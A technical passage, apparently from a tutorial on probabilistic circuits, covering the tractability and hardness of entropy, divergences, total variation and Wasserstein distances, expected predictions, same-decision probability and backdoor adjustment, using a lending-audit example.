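The three-component circuit is not deterministic, but its four states are easy to list. Their probabilities of 0.40, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.54 give an entropy of about 1.31 bits. Applying the rule for deterministic nodes anyway gives 1.57 bits for the choice of component plus 0.28 bits for the variation within components. The total, about 1.85 bits, is the entropy of the circuit with the label Z included. The extra 0.54 bits are the average uncertainty about which component produced a given state. Only the state (1,1), which occurs with probability 0.54, leaves any doubt about the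 component, because B and C are then equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty.

### Why logarithms and reciprocals are hard

Vergari and colleagues prove that summing log p(x) over all states is #P-hard without determinism. They reduce from counting the subsets of a list of positive whole numbers that sum to half the list's total. The list 1, 2, 3 has two such subsets, {3} and {1, 2}.

Let each state x select a subset, and let d(x) be the selected total minus the unselected total. Set w(x) = m·(d(x) − ½) for some large m. Since w is a constant plus one term per variable, e^(−w(x)) is a product of single-variable factors, and small circuits can compute both 1 + e^(−w(x)) and 2 + e^(−w(x)). The difference between their logarithms is

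log₂(2 + e^(−w(x))) − log₂(1 + e^(−w(x))).

If the selected subset is heavier than the rest, e^(−w(x)) is almost 0 and the difference is almost log₂ 2 = 1. Otherwise e^(−w(x)) is enormous and the difference is almost 0. The sum of the differences over all states therefore gives the number of heavier subsets. For the list 1, 2, 3, the heavier subsets are {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. By symmetry, three subsets are lighter, so the other two of the eight must be balanced.

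Both circuits are mixtures of fully factorised terms, so the problem is hard even for compatible circuits. The proof needs parameters such as e^(−2mk), where k is a number in the list. The length of such a parameter in ordinary digits is proportional to k, which is too long for the reduction because counting partitions is hard only when the numbers are very large. The reduction therefore assumes that a circuit may store its parameters as exponents.

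A different construction works with ordinary numbers. For a 3-SAT formula over n variables, let v(x) be the number of clauses that x violates. Exactly one setting of a clause's three variables violates it, so a mixture of fully factorised terms can compute 1 + W·v(x) for any constant W. With W = 4ⁿ, the reciprocal of this circuit is 1 on every satisfying assignment and less than 4⁻ⁿ on every other. The reciprocals therefore add up to almost exactly the number of satisfying assignments, which makes summing them #P-hard. For the two-clause formula used earlier, which only 000 and 110 violate, W is 64 and the total is 6 + 2/65, or about 6.03.

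The same circuit also works for logarithms. Replacing W by W² raises the logarithm by about log₂ W at each assignment that violates the formula and leaves it unchanged at the others. We can therefore count the violating assignments by comparing two sums of logarithms, one with W and one with W².

None of these circuits is normalised, but normalising them changes little. Dividing a circuit by its total T subtracts log T from every logarithm and multiplies every reciprocal by T. One upward pass computes T, so anyone who could compute the sums for the normalised circuit could recover the sums for the original circuit.

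### Entropy and mutual information without determinism

For entropy, Vergari and colleagues reduce from 3-UNSAT, the problem of deciding whether a 3-SAT formula has no satisfying assignment. They reuse the circuit β + γ from the hardness proof for squares. This circuit returns 2 on states that encode satisfying assignments and 0 or 1 on all others. In the sum −Σ_x p(x)·log₂ p(x), values of 0 and 1 contribute nothing and each value of 2 contributes −2, so the sum is 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

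Again the circuit is not a distribution, because its values on the two-clause formula total 8 + 49 = 57. If N is the number of satisfying assignments, dividing by 57 gives a distribution with entropy

log₂ 57 − 2N/57.

The entropy is about 5.62 bits when N = 6 and 5.83 bits when N = 0. An auditor who knew the entropy precisely enough could solve for N. Computing the exact entropy is therefore #P-hard, which is a stronger result than the coNP-hardness that Vergari and colleagues state.

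Mutual information measures how much knowing one group of variables reduces uncertainty about another. It equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). It can be hard to compute even on a deterministic circuit. The proof adds a variable Y that is 1 in the β half and 0 in the γ half, which makes the circuit deterministic. H(X,Y) and H(Y) are then easy to compute, but H(X) is the entropy of β + γ, which can be hard. On the two-clause formula, Y has an entropy of 0.585 bits and the mutual information is 0.585 − 12/57, or about 0.375 bits. The subtracted 12/57 comes from the six states that both halves support.

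For mutual information to be tractable by the same formula, the circuit must be deterministic and remain so after summing out either group. An auditor measuring the dependence between income and repayment should therefore check that three circuits are deterministic, one for the joint distribution and one for each marginal.

These results concern exact answers. Without determinism, an auditor can still estimate entropy by sampling states from the circuit and averaging log₂(1/p(x)). For the three-component circuit, 10,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.01 bits. The rule for deterministic nodes also gives an upper bound on the entropy of any circuit, because adding labels never reduces entropy.

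Rényi entropy gives a lower bound on Shannon entropy. It is a family of measures with an order α, defined for α other than 1 as log₂(Σ_x p(x)^α)/(1 − α). Shannon entropy is the limit at α = 1, and Rényi entropy never increases as α grows, so the order-2 value cannot exceed Shannon entropy. At order 2 the sum is the probability that two independent draws coincide, which was 0.4534 in the earlier calculation for the three-component circuit, so the Rényi entropy is 1.14 bits. Without listing the states, an auditor would know that the circuit's Shannon entropy lies between 1.14 and 1.85 bits.

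### Exact divergences between two circuits

Suppose last year's model p is the three-component circuit, and this year's model q is the same circuit with weights of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35 on A, B and C. The probability of (0,0) falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the probabilities of (0,1) and (1,0) each rise from 0.03 to 0.035, and the probability of (1,1) rises from 0.54 to 0.63.

The cross entropy, −Σ_x p(x)·log₂ q(x), is the average surprisal of last year's applicants under this year's model. Subtracting the entropy of p gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here about 0.033 bits. The Rényi divergence from the earlier backward trace approaches KL as its order approaches 1. The Itakura–Saito divergence depends only on the ratio p/q at each state. Squared loss sums the squared differences between p and q. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is the negative logarithm of Σpq/√(Σp²·Σq²), a ratio that measures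 how much p and q overlap.

In the table, s and t are the sizes of p and q, and both circuits are smooth and decomposable. Compatible pairs for the last two measures must also be structured-decomposable.

| Measure | Sufficient condition | Time | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | deterministic | s | #P-hard without determinism |
| Rényi entropy, order 2, 3, … | structured-decomposable | s^α | #P-hard on general circuits |
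| Rényi entropy, other positive orders | deterministic | s | not settled by the published proof |
| Cross entropy | compatible, q deterministic | s·t | #P-hard if q is not deterministic |
| KL divergence | compatible, both deterministic | s·t | #P-hard if q is not deterministic |
| Rényi divergence, real order | compatible, both deterministic | s·t | #P-hard at order 2 if q is not deterministic |
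| Itakura–Saito divergence | compatible, both deterministic | s·t | #P-hard if p is not deterministic |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, squared loss | compatible | s·t + s² + t² | #P-hard without compatibility |

Most of the hardness results follow from the sums above. If p is uniform, its cross entropy with q is a constant times Σ_x log q(x), and KL differs from that only by the known entropy of p. If q is uniform, the only unknown term in the Itakura–Saito divergence is the sum of log p(x). The Rényi divergence of order 2 from a uniform p requires the sum of 1/q(x), and the circuit 1 + W·v(x), with a larger W if necessary, extends the hardness result to every fixed order above 1. For squared loss and Cauchy–Schwarz, the sums of p² and q² are easy to compute on structured-decomposable circuits, so the difficulty comes entirely from the product p·q.

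The published claim about Rényi entropy is broader than its proof. Vergari and colleagues state that, without determinism, computing Rényi entropy is #P-hard for every positive real order, even on structured-decomposable circuits. The proof reduces from the sum of reciprocals, which corresponds to order −1. The claim cannot hold at order 2, where structured decomposability alone makes the query tractable. For a positive fractional order such as ½, determinism is enough to compute the entropy quickly, but this proof does not show that the query is hard without it.

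An auditor can use cross entropy to determine which of two deterministic candidates, q₁ or q₂, is closer to last year's p in KL divergence. The entropy of p cancels when one divergence is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the divergences is exactly the difference between the cross entropies. The circuit p need not be deterministic, but it must be compatible with both candidates.

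If q gives no probability to a state that p allows, the true KL divergence is infinite, but the circuit algorithm sums only over states that both models support and returns a finite number. For example, if this year's model dropped component A and weighted B and C equally, the restricted sum would be −0.44 bits. A negative value is a clear sign of mismatched supports, but a positive value does not rule them out, so the auditor should also compute the probability that p gives to the support of q. If q is deterministic and compatible with p, replacing its weights with 1 and its inputs with indicators of their supports gives a circuit for the support of q. One product of this circuit with p then gives the probability.

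### Running times

Vergari and colleagues timed these computations on pairs of circuits learned from 20 datasets. Entropy took less than a second on every dataset except DNA, where it took 4.4 seconds. KL took less than four seconds on 19 datasets and about 65 seconds on DNA. An older program written specifically for KL was faster on those 19 datasets but took 220 seconds on DNA.

The DNA circuits had sizes of 73,828 and 856,955, so their product could have about 63 billion edges in the worst case. The final circuit in the KL computation had only 3.1 million edges.

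All the circuits were deterministic and each pair was compatible, so the timings show only that the exact algorithms are practical when their conditions hold. An auditor comparing two ordinary learned mixtures could not use the exact KL algorithm.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance is ½·Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)|. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) explains that this equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any single event. The distance between last year's and this year's circuits is 0.10, which is the change in the probability of the state (0,0). So no group of applicants, however the auditor defines it, has changed its share by more than ten percentage points.

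*Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and Meel, 2024) proves that the exact distance is hard to compute even when all variables are independent in both distributions. Each circuit then needs only one product node, is deterministic, and is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit. KL divergence is easy to compute for such a pair. Total variation distance is harder because it contains an absolute value, which depends on whether p(x) exceeds q(x), or equivalently whether a sum of log-ratios, one per variable, is positive. Summing over the states where it is positive resembles counting the solutions of a knapsack problem.

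Sampling estimates the distance well enough for most purposes. The distance equals the average of max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x)) over states drawn from p. In the example, only (0,0) contributes, with a value of 0.25 and a probability of 0.40. Since every value lies between 0 and 1, about 26,500 samples estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of variables. Each sample requires one evaluation of each circuit, and the circuits need only be smooth and decomposable.

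Deciding whether two models are close or far apart takes fewer samples. *Testing Probabilistic Circuits* (Pote and Meel, 2021) presents a test that accepts pairs at a distance of at most 0.01 and rejects pairs at 0.2 or more, with 99% confidence. Pairs in between can receive either answer. The paper reports that 294 samples suffice, although the formula printed with its algorithm gives 1,328. For circuits that allow exact sampling and evaluation, 256 are enough by a standard bound on averages. The test answered correctly on all 475 pairs of weighted logical circuits tried in the paper, taking less than an hour per pair.

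Sampling cannot distinguish a distance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero. To do so, the auditor needs a relative approximation, whose error is a fixed percentage of the true distance. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) proves that computing such an approximation is NP-hard for sparse Bayesian networks. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gives an algorithm for distributions whose variables are independent. *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to mixtures, but the number of components appears in the exponent of the running time. For two three-component mixtures over 100 binary variables, the bound exceeds 10²³ steps. *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm for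 mixtures.

*Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, 2026) removed the exponential dependence on the number of components. Its method also covers any two smooth circuits that follow the same vtree, without requiring determinism, and the proof was checked in Lean. The method works up the vtree and keeps a small weighted set of partial assignments for each group of variables. Variables outside the group affect p − q only by changing the coefficients in a weighted sum of the group's node values. Those coefficients are not yet known when the set is chosen, so the method chooses one that approximately preserves the total absolute value of every possible weighted sum.

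Sum nodes only form new weighted sums, so they add no error. At a product node, the method pairs every retained assignment on one side with every retained assignment on the other, then reduces these pairs to a small set again. Each reduction adds a relative error, which the method sets low enough to keep the total error within the target.

The running time is polynomial but can be very large. With 100 binary variables, up to ten nodes per circuit for each group of variables, and a target error of 10%, the bound on the retained set is about 10 million assignments, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Pairing two such sets gives about 10¹⁴ combinations. Sampling is the better choice unless a very small distance matters.

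### Wasserstein distance

Total variation treats any two different states as equally far apart. If every applicant's recorded income rose by one dollar, the total variation distance could be 1. The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other. It is the smallest possible total of each amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If the distance between two states is the number of variables that differ, the Wasserstein distance between last year's and this year's circuits is 0.19. Of the 0.10 probability that leaves (0,0), 0.09 moves to (1,1), which changes two variables, and 0.01 moves to states that differ in one.

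Ciotinga and Choi (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that the version of optimal transport distance based on the longest move in the plan is coNP-hard to compute on circuits, even with determinism and structured decomposability. They describe the versions based on average cost, such as average distance or squared distance, as open. For numeric variables, Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2022) had already settled the squared case. In *Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard*, they prove that it is #P-hard to compute between a set of independent fair coins and a distribution with only two possible points. Small, compatible, deterministic circuits can represent both distributions.

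The proof starts from a knapsack problem and places the two points so that a state is closer to the first exactly when its items fit in the knapsack. The total cost is lowest when every state can move to its nearer point, which happens when the probability of the first point equals the fraction of states whose items fit. A binary search for the probability that minimises the distance therefore counts the knapsack's solutions. The argument needs extremely precise distances and points with arbitrary fractional coordinates, so it does not settle the question for circuits over yes-or-no variables.

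Ciotinga and Choi make the problem tractable by restricting the plans for moving probability. A plan must be a circuit that pairs nodes of p with nodes of q. At input nodes, the algorithm computes the exact distance between two single-variable distributions. At product nodes, it adds the children's distances. At sum nodes, it solves a small linear program that decides how much of each child's weight in p to match with each child in q. The circuits must be compatible but need not be deterministic. If the number of children per sum node is bounded, the algorithm runs in time proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes.

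Because the method considers fewer plans, its circuit Wasserstein distance is an upper bound on the true distance. The two are equal in the example, where the program moves 0.10 of A's weight to B and C and each unit moved adds 1.9 to the distance, giving 0.19. But the circuit distance can be positive between identical distributions. Suppose one circuit flips two independent fair coins, and another chooses X1=0 or X1=1 with equal probability and then flips a fair coin for X2. The program must match the first circuit's coin for X1 with each fixed value separately, so it returns 0.5 although the true distance is 0.

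A lower bound helps detect such cases. For binary variables, with each change counted as 1, the true distance is at least the sum of the absolute differences between the single-variable marginals. In the lender example, the probabilities that X1=1 and that X2=1 each change from 0.57 to 0.665. The lower bound is therefore 0.19, which confirms the circuit distance. For the two coin circuits, the bound is 0, so the auditor would know only that the true distance is between 0 and 0.5.

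On small random circuits, Ciotinga and Choi found an average correlation of 0.90 between the circuit distance and the true distance, compared with 0.29 for a standard sampling-based approximation. The circuit distance was less reliable for ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, which means it put roughly 15% of comparisons in the wrong order. Computing the circuit distance took less than five seconds per pair on circuits with more than 11,000 edges, learned from images of handwritten digits.

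### Choosing a measure

Before measuring the distance between two circuits over binary variables, an auditor can check whether they represent the same distribution. Pote and Meel describe a test by Darwiche and Huang that evaluates both circuits at one random point. The version for smooth and decomposable circuits replaces [X=1] with a random whole number r and [X=0] with 1 − r, using a separate r for each variable. Identical distributions always give equal results, while different ones give different results with probability at least 99% if there are 100 variables and the numbers are drawn from 1 to 10,000. The arithmetic must be exact, because rounding could hide a small difference or create a false one.

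If the circuits differ and are both deterministic and compatible, KL is a good first choice, as long as the support check succeeds. It also gives an upper bound on the total variation distance, √(KL/2) with KL in nats. In the lender example this bound is 0.106, close to the true distance of 0.10.

An auditor can still compute squared loss and Cauchy–Schwarz divergence exactly for compatible circuits without determinism, but both can be near zero when the models differ substantially. Squared loss is almost always tiny when there are many variables. Two uniform distributions over opposite halves of the states of 100 binary variables have a squared loss of about 3·10⁻³⁰, although they never produce the same state. Cauchy–Schwarz divergence corrects for this scale, but it depends mainly on the most probable states. If both models give one state a probability of 0.5 and spread the rest over separate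 sets of a trillion states, the divergence is almost 0, while the total variation distance is 0.5. An auditor who gets a value near zero from either measure should estimate total variation by sampling before concluding that nothing has changed.

Sampling is also the natural choice for incompatible circuits, since it needs no shared structure. It works less well for KL divergence than for total variation. A rare state to which q gives almost no probability can contribute much of the KL divergence, and a sample may miss it. If estimates from separate samples differ widely, or an estimate changes sharply when one state is added to the sample, the auditor should report total variation instead.

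The common mistake in computing entropy is to include the entropy of a mixture's hidden choices. The auditor can detect this by splitting a component into two identical copies, each with half the weight, which leaves the distribution unchanged. If component A, with weight 0.4, becomes two copies with weight 0.2 each, the entropy should stay at 1.31 bits. The rule for deterministic nodes instead gives 1.85 bits before the split and 2.25 bits after it, which is more than the 2-bit maximum for two binary variables.

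## Averaging a classifier's output and estimating the effect of an intervention

An auditor can use a circuit that describes a population to ask how decisions would turn out across it. For example, the auditor might ask what score a classifier gives applicants from one district on average, how often more information would overturn a refusal, or whether more borrowers would repay if the lender sent everyone a reminder. Each of these questions combines several operations and can be hard even on a deterministic, structured-decomposable circuit.

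### A classifier's average output

Let f(x) be the output of a classifier or scoring model on a record x. Its average over the circuit's distribution is called the expected prediction:

Σ_x p(x)f(x).

To average a classifier f's output over a distribution p, the auditor multiplies f by p and sums the product over all inputs. If f is a smooth and decomposable circuit and is compatible with p, the product algorithm computes the average in time proportional to |p||f|. To find the average within a subgroup, the auditor first conditions p on the attributes that define the group.

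For some models, the average output can be computed from marginals alone. The average of a linear score is the weighted sum of the features' averages. A decision tree reaches each leaf through a few conditions on single variables, so its average output is the sum, over all leaves, of the leaf's value times the marginal probability of reaching it. If an ensemble adds the outputs of its trees, its average is the sum of their averages. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, so 500 such trees need at most 32,000 passes through any smooth and decomposable circuit.

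Suppose a credit score on the three-component circuit adds points from two trees. The first tree gives 20 points if X1=1 and none otherwise. The second tree gives 5 points if X1=0, 10 if X1=1 and X2=0, and 30 if both variables equal 1. Their averages are 20·0.57 = 11.4 and 5·0.43 + 10·0.03 + 30·0.54 = 18.65, so the average score is 30.05.

Many classifiers then convert the score into a probability with the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If t = (score − 30)/10, the possible scores of 5, 30 and 50 become probabilities of 0.076, 0.5 and 0.881. The average of these probabilities is 0.523, but converting the average score gives 0.501, so the auditor cannot average the scores first and convert afterwards.

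Logistic regression applies σ to a weighted sum of the features. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that its average output is #P-hard to compute even when the features are independent fair coins. The proof uses the same subset-counting problem that makes sums of logarithms hard. As before, d(x) is the selected total minus the unselected total. When m is large, σ(m·(d(x) − ½)) is almost 1 for subsets that outweigh the unselected numbers and almost 0 for the rest. For the list 1, 2, 3, the average is almost 3/8, so 3 of the 8 subsets are heavier. By symmetry, 3 are lighter, and the remaining 2 are balanced.

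The obstacle here is writing the logistic regression f as a smooth and decomposable circuit. No efficient procedure can do this for every logistic regression, unless counting satisfying assignments is easy. The product of p and f is not an obstacle, because a distribution over independent features is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit.

An approximate average is much easier to compute. A classifier's output lies between 0 and 1, so, as with total variation, averaging it over about 26,500 records sampled from the circuit gives an estimate within 0.01 of the exact average with 99% confidence. This works for any classifier the auditor can run, including a neural network. Rare subgroups are no harder, because the auditor can condition the circuit on the subgroup and sample from the result.

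### Regression circuits

*On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger family of models with tractable averages, called regression circuits. A regression circuit is a smooth, decomposable and deterministic logical circuit with a number attached to each input of its or-gates. To compute its output for a record, one starts at the top, follows the one true input of each or-gate and every input of each and-gate, and adds up the numbers along the way.

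The average is tractable if the regression circuit g and the probabilistic circuit p follow the same vtree. The algorithm works on pairs of nodes, one from each circuit. At a pair of sum and or-gate nodes, it combines the results for all pairs of children. At a pair of product and and-gate nodes, the left and right parts are independent under p, and g adds their scores. With L and R for the events that the left and right parts of the logical circuit are true, the contribution is

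P(R)·E[g_L] + P(L)·E[g_R],

where E[g_L] and E[g_R] count only records for which L and R hold, respectively. The whole computation takes time proportional to |p||g|, and p need not be deterministic. A similar recursion gives the average of the kth power of the output in time k²|p||g|, so the auditor can compute its variance too.

Computing a classifier's average output is #P-hard if its circuit and the distribution's circuit follow different vtrees. The circuits β and γ from the proof about products also show this. Dividing γ by its total of 49 gives a distribution, and β can serve as a regression circuit that returns 1 or 0. On the two-clause formula, the average output of β is 6/49, and multiplying by 49 recovers the number of satisfying assignments, six. Khosravi and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training both circuits on one vtree. An auditor who receives a classifier from one team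 and a circuit from another can seldom expect the two to share a vtree.

Applying the logistic function to a regression circuit makes computing the average NP-hard again, even with a shared vtree. Khosravi and colleagues suggest approximating the function by the first few terms of its Taylor series and computing the average of each term exactly. In the credit-score example, whose true average is 0.523, a first-order expansion around the average score gives 0.501, and a third-order expansion gives 0.551, which is slightly less accurate. When the expansion point is near t = 0, the series diverges for any t more than about 3.1 away from that point, so adding terms may not improve the answer.

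The experiments tested expected predictions as a way to handle missing data. On four regression datasets, averaging the prediction over the missing features gave smaller errors than filling them in with means, medians, the most probable values or a standard multiple-imputation method. On two image datasets, the first-order approximation also classified more accurately than these alternatives. That comparison measured classification accuracy, not how close the approximation was to the true average.

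A simulated audit of a model that predicts yearly US health insurance costs is closer to an auditor's work. The average predicted cost was $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers. It was $14,170 for women and $13,196 for men. For female smokers with one child, the average was $30,974 in the southeast (standard deviation $11,229) and $27,250 in the southwest (standard deviation $7,717).

Only four records in the data matched the first of these last two descriptions, and only three matched the second. The circuit supplements these few records with patterns learned from other people, so the averages are exact for the circuit but may be poor estimates for the real groups.

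The $974 difference between women and men also doesn't show that the model uses gender, because the two groups may differ in age or smoking. To measure how the model uses gender directly, the auditor can set the recorded gender to each value in turn, average the predictions over the same distribution of the other features, and compare the results. This requires two expected predictions and no further assumptions about how the data arose, though it misses any effect of gender that passes through other features.

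*Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (2025) applies circuits to regression as well. Its models allow exact computation of averages, variances and Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variance is due to each input.

### Would the decision stand?

Lenders and doctors often decide before they have every relevant fact. The same-decision probability is the probability that a decision would stay the same if they observed some further variables X. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with evidence e because the probability of repayment, p(Y=1|e), is below a threshold T. The same-decision probability is then

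Σ_x p(x|e)·[p(Y=1|x,e) < T],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For an approval, the condition becomes p(Y=1|x,e) ≥ T.

In the three-component circuit, let X2=1 mean that an applicant will repay and X1=1 that the applicant has a steady job. With no information about an applicant, the probability of repayment is 0.57, so a lender that requires at least 0.6 refuses. Learning that the applicant has a steady job would raise the probability to 0.947, and learning the opposite would lower it to 0.03/0.43, or about 0.07. The refusal would therefore stand only if the applicant has no steady job, which has probability 0.43. This low probability suggests that the lender should ask about employment before refusing.

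*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) gives an example in which a doctor operates if the probability of a disease exceeds 90% and wants to know whether two further tests could change the decision. On Bayesian networks, deciding whether the same-decision probability exceeds a given value is complete for the class PP^PP, which contains NP^PP, the class of marginal MAP. The standard problem for PP^PP is to decide whether most settings of some variables make a formula true for most settings of the others. This problem nests one count inside another, as the same-decision probability nests the probability of Y inside a sum over x.

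In a smooth and decomposable circuit, two passes give p(Y=1|x,e) for any x, so the inner count is easy and the decision problem drops to PP. Sampling also becomes practical, because the auditor can draw values of X given the evidence and check exactly whether each would change the decision. This takes no more samples than estimating a classifier's average output.

The exact value is still #P-hard on circuits, even when Y is the only hidden choice. Suppose repayment and default are equally likely. Three independent features occur with probabilities 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 among applicants who repay, and 0.499, 0.498 and 0.497 among those who default. With a threshold of 0.501, the lender initially refuses. If the features are given weights 1, 2 and 3, observing them raises the repayment probability past the threshold only if the features present have a greater total weight than those absent.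 This happens in three of the eight combinations, which are almost equally likely, so the refusal stands with probability almost 5/8. With a longer list of larger weights and smaller differences between the probabilities, the same construction encodes the general problem of counting the subsets of a list of numbers that sum to half the total.

This circuit has a single sum node, with one child for repayment and one for default. It is deterministic and structured-decomposable, but not X-deterministic, because both children are nonzero for every setting of the features. A circuit built on a constrained vtree, which branches on the variables in X before the others, is X-deterministic. Darwiche reports that logical circuits built this way solve the standard PP^PP problem in linear time.

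On an X-deterministic circuit, the auditor first sums out every variable except X and Y. Any setting of X then leads down to a single node that depends on Y alone. All other factors multiply the probabilities of Y=1 and Y=0 equally, so they cancel from p(Y=1|x,e). The auditor can compare that probability with T at each such node and set the node to 0 if the decision would change. The auditor then makes one more upward pass and divides the result by the probability of the evidence to get the same-decision probability.

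Wang and colleagues list two further conditions for this query, ordinary determinism and X-firstness. They need determinism because they start from a logical circuit with separate weights. X-firstness requires each product node to keep all the variables outside X together in one child, unless each child contains only variables in X or only variables outside it. With a single decision variable Y and everything else summed out, X-firstness holds automatically. For this query, an auditor with an X-deterministic circuit therefore doesn't have to convert it to an X-first one, a change that Wang and colleagues prove makes some small X-deterministic circuits exponentially larger.

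### What an intervention would change

A lender might notice that borrowers who receive payment reminders repay less often than others and wonder whether to stop sending the reminders. Suppose half the borrowers have high incomes and half have low incomes, and the lender sends reminders to 20% of the high-income borrowers and 80% of the low-income borrowers.

| Income | Repaid without reminder | Repaid with reminder |
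|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 95% |
| Low | 50% | 60% |

Overall, 67% of borrowers who get reminders repay, compared with 82% of those who don't. Reminders look harmful only because the lender sends most of them to borrowers with low incomes. Within each income group, borrowers who get reminders are more likely to repay.

Backdoor adjustment estimates what would happen if the lender treated everyone alike. With X for the treatment, Y for the outcome and Z for the variables that influence both, it computes

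Σ_z p(z)·p(y|x,z).

This calculation weights each income group by its share of all borrowers instead of its share of borrowers who received reminders. The repayment rate would be 0.5·0.95 + 0.5·0.60 = 77.5% if everyone received a reminder and 70% if nobody did.

Interpreting this as an effect of reminders requires assumptions that the circuit can't supply. The auditor has to know or assume that income affects who receives reminders and that no unrecorded factor affects both reminders and repayment. If income were instead recorded after the reminders and partly resulted from them, adjusting for it could remove some of the effect the auditor wants to measure. Both situations can produce the same distribution, and therefore the same circuit. Causal assumptions are usually stated as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the auditor has to defend it with knowledge of how the lender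 works.

### Tracing the adjustment through a circuit

Written in terms of joint probabilities, the formula is

Σ_z p(z)·p(x,y,z)/p(x,z).

The auditor sums variables out of the circuit to get p(z), p(x,z) and p(x,y,z), takes the reciprocal of p(x,z), multiplies the three resulting circuits and sums over z. The marginals are easy to compute, but taking the reciprocal requires the circuit for p(x,z) to be deterministic. Determinism of the original circuit does not guarantee this, because summing out Y can make the circuit non-deterministic.

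Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, prove that backdoor adjustment is #P-hard on smooth and decomposable circuits, even if they are also structured-decomposable and deterministic. The proof needs only one yes-or-no treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. It uses a circuit that returns e^(−w(z)) when X=1 and Y=0, and 1 in the other three cases, where w(z) is a weighted sum of the variables in Z plus a constant. For x=1 and y=1, each term of the adjustment is

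(3 + e^(−w(z)))/(1 + e^(−w(z))) = 1 + 2σ(w(z)).

Adding these terms over n binary variables gives 2ⁿ plus twice the total output of a logistic regression over all settings of its features. Computing the adjustment therefore solves the hard averaging problem from the start of this section. The circuit is deterministic because it branches on X and Y, but summing out Y leaves 1 + e^(−w(z)), which is not a deterministic sum because both terms are positive for every z.

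The circuit may have to store its parameters as exponents, as with the published proof about logarithms. Replacing e^(−w(z)) with the earlier clause count W·v(z) avoids this. An extra variable that labels the clauses keeps the circuit deterministic until the auditor sums that variable out. On the two-clause formula with W = 64, the adjustment totals 8 + 2·6.03, or about 20.06, which again gives the number of satisfying assignments, six.

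The theorem concerns exact answers, but an auditor can estimate the adjustment for one treatment and one outcome by sampling z from p(z), computing p(y|x,z) exactly for each sample and averaging the results. The difference between two treatments can range from −1 to 1, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 samples, each evaluated under both treatments.

The reciprocal also needs care where p(x,z) is zero. If no borrower with a high income received a reminder, the data contain no information about how reminders affect that group. The circuit algorithm sets the reciprocal of 0 to 0, which drops the group from the sum. The auditor can detect this by adding the results over all outcomes y. The total is the share of the population for which the treatment has nonzero probability, so a total below 1 means the estimate leaves some people out.

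### Building determinism into the vtree

The adjustment can be computed in quadratic time if the circuit is structured-decomposable and (X∪Z)-deterministic, because the marginal p(x,z) is then deterministic. If the auditor fixes one treatment x in advance, determinism with respect to Z together with any subset of X is enough, including Z alone. An auditor who receives a finished structured-decomposable circuit can sum out everything except X and Z, then apply the product test for determinism to the result.

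Wang and Kwiatkowska introduce md-vtrees (marginal determinism vtrees) to build circuits with the right property. An md-vtree is a vtree whose nodes are each labelled with a set of variables. Every sum node whose scope matches a vtree node must have at most one nonzero child once the variables in that vtree node's label are fixed. The special label U imposes no such requirement. The circuit is Q-deterministic if the label of every vtree node whose scope overlaps Q is a subset of Q.

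A vtree over four variables might split V1 and V2 from V3 and V4, then separate each pair. Under ordinary determinism, each node's label contains all the variables below it, which guarantees Q-determinism only when Q contains all four variables. In a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, an older kind of circuit, the variables on the left of each split determine which child is nonzero. The labels are then {V1, V2} at the root, {V1} on the left and {V3} on the right. These labels also guarantee Q-determinism when Q is {V1, V2} or {V1, V2, V3}, so the circuit can answer more questions, but it can represent fewer distributions at a given size.

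Wang and Kwiatkowska give an algorithm that finds the least restrictive labels for a chosen vtree and a list of required sets. For backdoor adjustment, a convenient vtree first separates X and Z from Y. The root gets the label X∪Z, each node on the X and Z side gets its own scope as its label, and each node on the Y side gets U. The circuit can therefore model the outcome Y with unrestricted mixtures.

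A sum node must give probability zero to some states if it is deterministic with respect to two sets of variables, neither of which contains the other, but not with respect to the variables they share. For example, [X=0]·[Y=0] + [X=1]·[Y=1] is both X-deterministic and Y-deterministic, but it rules out (0,1) and (1,0). Requiring both kinds of determinism to make mutual information between two groups of variables tractable would therefore force the model to exclude combinations that may occur in reality.

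Wang and colleagues later found a faster method for circuits that are Z-deterministic as well as (X∪Z)-deterministic. In these circuits, the factors p(z) and p(y|x,z) divide the values of Z in the same way, so multiplying them takes linear instead of quadratic time. The circuit also no longer has to be structured-decomposable. A circuit can satisfy both determinism requirements by branching first on Z and then on X.

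They also reduced the time needed to compute a related formula, frontdoor adjustment, from cubic to quadratic. Frontdoor adjustment applies when an unrecorded factor affects both the treatment X and the outcome Y, but the treatment affects the outcome only through recorded variables Z that meet certain causal conditions. The formula is Σ_z p(z|x)·Σ_x′ p(x′)p(y|x′,z), and the computation requires a structured-decomposable circuit that is both X-deterministic and (X∪Z)-deterministic.

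### Exact answers from learned circuits

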